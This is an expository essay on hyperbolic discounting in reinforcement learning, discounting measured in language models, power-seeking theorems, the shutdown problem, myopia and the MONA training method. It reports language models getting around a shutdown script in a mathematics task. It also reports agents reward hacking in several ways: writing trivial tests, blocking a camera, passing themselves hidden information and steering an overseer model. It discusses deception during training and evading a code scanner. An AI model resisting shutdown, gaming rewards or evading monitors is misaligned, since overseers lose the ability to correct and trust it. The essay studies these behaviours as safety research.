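The usual Bellman update does not work with hyperbolic discounting. With k = 1, the weights on successive rewards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The multiplier for one more step of delay is 1/2 at first and 10/11 by the tenth step, so there is no fixed γ to put into V = r + γV′.

Fedus and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the hyperbolic curve as a weighted mix of geometric curves:

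1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)·γᵗ dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1).

With k = 1, every γ has the same weight, and the formula is a plain average: the average of γ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, the average of γ² is 1/3, and so on. The formula is Sozou's average over hazard rates, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ). Because a return is a weighted sum of rewards, the same mix applies to the Q-values of any fixed policy:

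Q_hyperbolic(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)·Q_γ(s, a) dγ.

The agent approximates this integral as follows:

1. The designer chooses a finite set of discount factors, with more of them close to 1.
2. A shared neural network processes the state. For each discount factor γᵢ, a small output layer then estimates the Q-value of every action.
3. Each output layer learns from the same experience through an ordinary Bellman update with its own γᵢ.
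4. The agent multiplies each layer's Q-values by (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ)·w(γᵢ), adds them up, and takes the action with the highest total.

The extra layers add little computation, because the network performs most of its computation only once. The designer fixes the weights by choosing k, whereas a later agent by Samiei and colleagues learns its weights and varies them by state.

The approximation is worst at long delays, because a mix of geometric curves cannot fall more slowly than the curve with the largest discount factor γ, whatever the weights. In Pathworld, a simple test environment, the mean squared error in the agent's values was 0.002 when the largest γ was 0.999, 0.233 when it was 0.99, and 1.638 when it was 0.95.

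Another problem is that the formula for Q-values holds only if they are all for the same policy. Fedus and colleagues train the output layers with "standard Q-learning", but do not specify which policy each layer evaluates. Standard Q-learning updates each Q-value as if the agent will take the action with the highest Q-value at the next step. If each layer applies this rule to its own Q-values, each learns the value of the best policy for its own γ, and these policies can differ.

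The weighted sum can then be too high. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. It can take a reward of 3.5 now or enter a corridor, where it will choose between 4 after one step and 10 after five. For the layer with γ = 0.5, the best plan is to take the 4, so the corridor is worth 2. For the layer with γ = 0.9, the best plan is to wait for the 10, so the corridor is worth 5.9. The average is 3.95, so the agent enters. But it cannot follow both plans. Under the mixed discount function, taking the 4 is worth 2.8 and waiting for the 10 is worth 3.1, so the agent should have taken the 3.5.

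### Results in Pathworld and Atari

In Pathworld, the agent's only decision is which path to follow to its end. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i. During training, the agent faces no hazard and discounts hyperbolically. In the test, rewards are undiscounted, but each episode has a new hidden hazard rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05. The true average reward from path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²).

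Path 10 takes 100 steps and is worth 10/6 = 1.67 on average, but an agent with γ = 0.975 values it at only 10 × 0.975¹⁰⁰ = 0.80. The agent still chooses correctly when all the paths are open, because the path it values most, path 4, is one of the two best. But if only paths 1 and 10 were open, it would value path 1 at 0.98 and choose it, even though path 10 is worth more on average (1.67 compared with 0.95).

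Fedus and colleagues measured how far each agent's values were from the true ones. The table gives the mean squared error across paths.

| True distribution of hazard rates | Agent's discounting | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 (correct) | 0.002 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
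| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| Exponential, mean 0.05 | Geometric, several values of γ | 0.566 to 2.809 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Geometric, γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| Uniform, mean 0.05 | Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

The hyperbolic agent is almost exact when its beliefs are correct, but when they are mistaken, its advantage over an agent with a well-chosen γ is small or disappears. Halving k makes its error larger than that of the best geometric agent, and under uniform hazard rates, γ = 0.975 does nearly as well as the hyperbolic curve. However, a badly chosen γ can do far worse.

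Pathworld involves only one decision, so all the output layers evaluate the same future, and the problem of differing policies cannot arise. The agent also has no later decision at which it could reverse its choice.

Fedus and colleagues added their hyperbolic discounting method to Rainbow, a strong agent that learns Q-values, and tested it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games, which involve long sequences of decisions. They did three training runs per game, and the hyperbolic agent scored higher than Rainbow in 14 of the 19 games.

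The hyperbolic agent differed from the baseline in two ways. It learned Q-values for many discount factors, and it chose actions using a hyperbolic mix of those Q-values. To separate the two effects, Fedus and colleagues trained another agent, Multi-Rainbow, which also learned Q-values for many discount factors but used only one of them to choose actions. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent, so the gain in Atari came mainly from the extra learning task, probably because predicting rewards over several horizons helps the shared network learn more useful features.

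The Atari experiment was also a weak test of hyperbolic discounting. The games pose little of the uncertain, lasting danger that would justify it. The listed settings for Multi-Rainbow also include ten discount factors, the largest being 0.99. If the hyperbolic agent used the same set, its weights on distant rewards fell at least as fast as those of an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99, so it lacked the slowly falling tail that distinguishes a hyperbolic curve.

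Fedus and colleagues then ran Multi-Rainbow on all 60 Atari games. It scored higher than Rainbow in 39 and lower in 18. Some differences were very large. In *Seaquest*, Multi-Rainbow scored about 65,000 and Rainbow about 11,800, while in *Private Eye*, Multi-Rainbow scored about 900 and Rainbow about 21,600. Each game had only three runs, so chance may explain much of the difference in any one game.

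### Later methods that keep track of time

The agent built by Fedus and colleagues has the same policy at every time step, so it restarts its discount curve at each decision. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) use an agent that keeps track of time instead. At time t, their agent weights a reward at a later time T by s(T)/s(t), like the agent that updates its beliefs about the hazard rate. Its value function depends on both the state and the time, and a neural network learns this function by solving a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation.

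They tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, the agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. It spends at first, when the risk of the task ending soon seems high, and starts investing once it has survived for a while. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. It typically collects the small reward first and later heads for the large one. An agent with geometric discounting shows no such change over time in either problem.

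Schultheis and colleagues call these changes preference reversals, but they are consistent in Lattimore and Hutter's sense, because the agent can plan them from the start. They are also the opposite of the impulsive reversals seen in people, because the agent becomes more patient as time passes.

The method requires a model of the environment and a finite set of actions, and Schultheis and colleagues expect it to be slow on large problems. They also show when hyperbolic returns are finite. If the agent's beliefs about the hazard rate follow a gamma distribution, which generalizes the exponential, the discount function is 1/(1 + t/β)^α. With bounded rewards, returns are finite if α is greater than 1. The standard hyperbolic curve has α = 1 and does not meet this condition, so Fedus and colleagues consider only episodes that end.

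*Decoupling Time and Risk* also uses a policy that depends on time, but its agent can learn it without a model of the environment. The discount factor at each step is the next weight on the discount curve divided by the current one. For tasks of known length, backward induction gives the optimal policy. The paper's method outperformed its time-inconsistent baseline, the agent of Fedus and colleagues.

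The same work shows that hyperbolic discounting can lead an agent to choose earlier or later rewards than geometric discounting does, depending on its attitude to risk. In a small grid, one target gives a reward of either 40 or 0 after two moves, with equal probability, and another gives either 70 or 0 after four. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.8, a risk-neutral agent values them at 16.0 and 17.9 and chooses the later one. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the values are 10.0 and 8.75, so it chooses the earlier one. The grid also has safer targets further away, and hyperbolic discounting leads risk-averse agents to choose a later target than geometric discounting does. The hyperbolic curve is steeper over the first few steps but flatter after that, so once an agent has rejected the risky targets nearby, waiting longer reduces the value of a reward by less.

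### Time preferences measured in language models

Researchers have also looked for hyperbolic discounting in large language models, which developers do not deliberately build to discount this way. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which the model would be indifferent. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, for example, its weight on a one-year delay is 1/2.

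For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, a hyperbolic curve fitted these weights closely and a geometric curve fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with scale and the geometric fit worsened. This trend excludes models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the hyperbolic shape as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. The shape alone does not establish this, because the weight also depends on k. A reward 60 months away keeps 63% of its value if k is 0.01 per month, but less than 2% if k is 1. The experiment also does not show that the models are time-inconsistent, since all the choices are made from the same point in time.

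*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how steeply language models discount, using a 27-item questionnaire designed for people. Values of k were below 0.005 per day in the models, compared with about 0.013 in people, which makes the models' discounting three to eight times less steep. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at k = 0.013 and in 200 days at k = 0.005.

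These preferences were unstable, however. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, one with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also offered a small Qwen3 model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline after which the money would not count. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

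A model's stated preference between sums of money differs from the discount factor used to train it. In training, γ applies to tokens or turns, whereas the delays in the questionnaires are months that exist only in the prompt, and the model never receives the money. A model trained with γ = 1 can still say it would rather have $1,000 now. It may have learned such answers from human writing or from training that rewarded particular responses.

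Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the Qwen3 model's stated time preference without retraining it, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it ran. The most effective setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. At higher strengths, the model's writing got worse.

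## Horizon length, power-seeking and short-sightedness as a safety property

The further ahead an agent looks, the more it tends to gain from keeping its options open. Suppose an agent has two actions. One leads straight to a final state, where the agent stays and collects that state's reward forever. The other leads to a hub, from which the agent can move to any of three other final states. Each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

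Call the reward of the single final state a, the hub's reward h, and the largest reward among the other three final states m. Up to a common factor, the direct route is worth a and the hub is worth (1−γ)h + γm. Since a is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below some number in that range equals the number. The chance that the hub is better is therefore the average of (1−γ)h + γm. On average h is 1/2 and the largest of three draws is 3/4, so

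P(hub is optimal) = (1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

A myopic agent (γ = 0) goes to the hub half the time, because it compares only the next reward on each side. The probability of going to the hub is 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.75 as γ nears 1. If the hub led to 99 final states, the probability would be 0.94 at γ = 0.9, but still 0.5 at γ = 0.

If the agent must pass through k states before it can choose among the three, the probability that the longer route is optimal becomes 1/2 + γᵏ/4. For k = 10, this is 0.59 at γ = 0.9 and 0.73 at γ = 0.99. Options beyond the effective horizon have little influence on the choice.

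### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a general theory. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the best return the agent can get from state s under a given reward function, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E averages over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. An action seeks power if it leads to states with more power than the alternatives. In the example, a final state has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4, whatever γ is. The discount factor changes only the share of reward functions for which the hub is worth visiting.

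The theorems do not need random, independent rewards. Turner and colleagues say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states support the claim as contradict it. For instance, suppose one of the five states after the start has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. For any γ between 0 and 1, the direct route is better in one of the five arrangements and the hub is better in the other four.

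One of their results holds at every γ, but only if the futures open to the agent after one action contain a step-for-step copy of those open after the other. For example, an agent might choose between two rooms, each with two inner states. It can stay in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. Everything possible on the left has a counterpart on the right, so going right is optimal for most reward functions at any γ. The hub fails this condition because it delays the agent's arrival by a step.

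Another result covers many more environments but needs γ close to 1, though it sets no numerical threshold. It depends on how many places the agent could end up permanently, because rewards collected on the way hardly matter to a very patient agent. Given any one final state, most reward functions lead such an agent to end up elsewhere if it can reach at least two others. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while survival leaves thousands of other long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including those unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown, which designers often represent as a final state.

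Power-seeking is not always more likely to be optimal. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, describes a small environment with a dead end on one side and a state that allows a further move on the other. For one skewed distribution of rewards and a suitable γ, the dead end is optimal about 91% of the time.

### What the theorems leave open

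Turner has since rejected this work as a guide to AI safety. In a note added to the informal account in May 2023, he calls it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. The theorems describe policies that are optimal for a reward function. In practice, reward adjusts a policy during training, and the resulting policy need not be optimal or have reward as its goal. The original paper had already warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, and later work dropped the assumption of optimality.

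In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems do not establish a threat to humanity. Power in this sense is the ability to achieve whatever goals the agent has, so an agent that wants to save whales also benefits from it. The theorems may show that many agents would avoid shutdown, but they do not show that many would want enough power to disempower people, which the argument for catastrophe requires.

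Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland now offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same theorem going there is optimal for most reward functions. In the hub example, if the direct route led to nine such states instead of one, the hub would be optimal only about a quarter of the time for γ near 1. If this would work on real agents, the danger is easy to remove. If it would not, because a capable agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

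Training does not pick at random among the rearrangements of a reward function, so the share of them that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained agent will avoid it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems don't provide the evidence about training needed to settle that question.

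Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited claim, using decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes instead of discounted rewards. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, but two options often can't be ranked by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the theory makes no prediction. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal.

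### Patience and the off switch

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley links patience to resisting shutdown. Thornley assumes that a numerical utility measures how far an agent achieves its goals at each step, and calls an agent minimally patient if it sometimes accepts less utility now for more later. Thornley proves that such an agent will in some cases give up utility earlier to prevent or cause a later press of its shutdown button. The more patient the agent is, the more utility it will give up.

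The proof compares a future in which the agent keeps running with one in which someone shuts it down partway through:

- If the agent prefers to keep running, patience means there is a third future that it likes even better, with less utility early and more later. It therefore prefers this third future to shutdown as well, and will accept the early loss to avoid shutdown.
- If the agent prefers shutdown, the same reasoning in reverse shows that it will accept an early loss to bring shutdown about.
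- If the agent is indifferent, both conclusions follow.

In Thornley's example, an agent that discovers facts should, to be of much use, prefer finding 101 facts at the next step to finding 50 now. Suppose it is also indifferent between shutting down now and shutting down after a step in which it finds nothing. It will then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. An agent that discounts geometrically does this whenever γ is above 50/101, or about 0.495. If it expects to find 101 facts at every future step, it will give up as many as 909 facts now to avoid shutdown at γ = 0.9, and 9,999 at γ = 0.99.

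Impatience is therefore a partial remedy, and Thornley considers training agents on time-discounted rewards. But patience also makes agents useful. Since each action begins a new step, an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to be "flailing wildly". A moderately impatient agent is safe only if manipulating the button always requires a larger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make, which designers would have to guarantee. The proof also assumes that the agent can rank any two futures, and Thornley is exploring agents that don't satisfy this assumption.

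How readily current systems resist shutdown is a separate, empirical question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models worked through mathematics problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting entirely when told exactly how to comply. The models may have been trying to finish the task, which doesn't require caring about anything beyond the current episode. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake, so the results are little guide to how models would behave in a catastrophe.

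### The case for myopic agents

If patience gives agents a reason to resist control, making them less patient might make them safer. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) applies this argument to deception. A deceptive agent behaves well during training, at the expense of its own goals, so that it can pursue them later. A myopic agent, which never gives up anything now for a later benefit, has no reason to do this. Similarly, a myopic agent that imitates a person would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

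One test case for myopia is a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent should always press it. An agent that refuses gives up reward now to get more later, as a deceptive agent would.

Xu and Hubinger then describe how a myopic agent might still refuse to press the button. It may reason that its predecessor thinks as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if it refrains, it probably gets 0. Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. Suppose pressing the button costs every agent after step 1,000 a reward of 10. An agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being past that step does better if agents like it refrain. An agent could also have a short-term goal that happens to be harmful, which in the extreme case could simply be not to press the button.

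The hub example shows another limit of myopia, since the agent still avoids the direct route half the time at γ = 0. Myopia removes the general incentive to keep options open, but it doesn't make an agent accept shutdown when resisting brings immediate reward.

The main drawback of short-sightedness is that it makes an agent less capable. An agent that looks only one step ahead cannot work out for itself that a first step with little immediate reward, such as writing a plan, leads to a good result, so it needs another source of foresight to be useful.

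### MONA: foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose that an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. MONA replaces the second term with an approval reward:

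r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. The agent is trained as if γ = 0, but it can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later if the overseer can see in advance why they are useful.

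The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want, and the multi-step kind requires at least two actions in combination. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the lack of monitoring.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. When an ordinary agent acts at step i, it has a control incentive over the states and rewards from step i onward. A MONA agent has one only over the state, immediate reward and approval at step i. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a hack for its later self to finish, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

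In the main experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote test cases, and an automated grader rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, without checking whether they covered the whole problem. The model then wrote code and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Both training methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training let the second reward influence the first step.

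With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. This pattern held on average over ten runs per method. The setting was artificial in one respect, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. In a second two-step task, about loan applications, ordinary training led a model to pass itself hidden information, while MONA did not.

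A small gridworld made it possible to vary the horizon. It contains two blocks, and the agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the agent can use one block to obstruct the camera's view and then push both in. The approval reward came from the values of a policy that behaves as intended, sometimes with random noise added.

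With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agents with the shortest horizons failed at the task. Even with a lot of noise, some agents with intermediate horizons did the task without learning to block the camera. Their horizon is constant, so their plans can be inconsistent, and Farquhar and colleagues say the effects of this are hard to predict.

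### The limits of MONA

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A chatbot can also flatter its users in a single step. Designers therefore have to make steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps for a highly capable system.

The protection also depends on how the overseer forms its approval. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval reward. Multi-step hacking returned, because the agent learned to steer the frozen copy. An overseer who rewards each action based on the final outcome recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. The safest overseers approve only of steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this also restricts the agent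 most.

MONA agents also miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it. For this reason, and because systems could still do only limited harm, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advised better monitoring instead, and warned against using the monitor's verdict as a reward in long-horizon training. For example, an agent that earns money by sending out malicious code could learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not look useful to the overseer.

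*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the original gridworld experiment and adds a learned approval signal. It treats as an open problem how far approval can depend on outcomes before the protection fails. This matters because most practical ways of automating approval use some information about outcomes.

### Why short-sighted training need not give a short-sighted agent

Setting γ = 0 limits what one part of the training process rewards, but other parts may still favour agents that act for the long term. In population-based training, many agents learn in parallel, and an outer loop periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Suppose each agent learns with γ = 0 and faces Xu and Hubinger's button. Pressing always earns 1 more within an episode, but over many episodes agents that press average −9 and agents that refrain average 0. An outer loop that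 compares total scores will therefore copy the agents that refrain.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020), agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own later selves. Cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward but improved its situation at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should always defect, but some learned to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, an outer optimisation loop. Similar loops also produced far-sighted behaviour in supervised learning.

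Some agents that learned Q-values cooperated even without an outer loop. This can happen when an agent tends to repeat its actions. Cooperation then usually follows earlier cooperation, so the immediate reward is higher on steps where the agent cooperates. The agent then credits the current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Developers can also act as an outer loop when they compare training runs, adjust settings and keep the models that do best on long tasks. This selection is much weaker than an automated loop because it chooses among far fewer candidates, and it is unclear how much far-sightedness it can produce.

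Long-term goals might also come from the training data. A language model trained only to predict the next token writes coherent paragraphs because the human text it learned from is coherent. It could likewise acquire long-term aims by imitating people who have them. Such models already produce choices between payments years apart, far beyond the length of any training episode.

Long-term goals could also arise through generalisation. An agent rewarded each day for the stamps it collects might learn to collect stamps before midnight, or simply to collect stamps. The second goal is simpler and earns the same reward in training, but it has no time limit. Rewards based on forecasts raise a similar problem. If a reviewer scores each software change by how many users it will eventually attract, a model can score well by learning to predict user growth and choosing changes that increase it. MONA's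 approval reward is a forecast of this kind, so a MONA agent could come to care about the long-term result itself. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacks. A model that already has long-term goals may still pursue them.

Training could even favour long-term goals directly. An agent with a mistaken short-term goal loses reward whenever that goal conflicts with the training task. If its goal were long-term, it might do the task as asked to avoid correction, and so earn more reward. The cases for data and generalisation as sources of long-term goals are theoretical, whereas Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect of an outer loop in small experiments. Training can also discourage long-term goals. When it includes situations like the button, updates based on immediate reward penalise agents that give up immediate reward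 for a later benefit, but these updates cannot correct behaviour that appears only after training ends.
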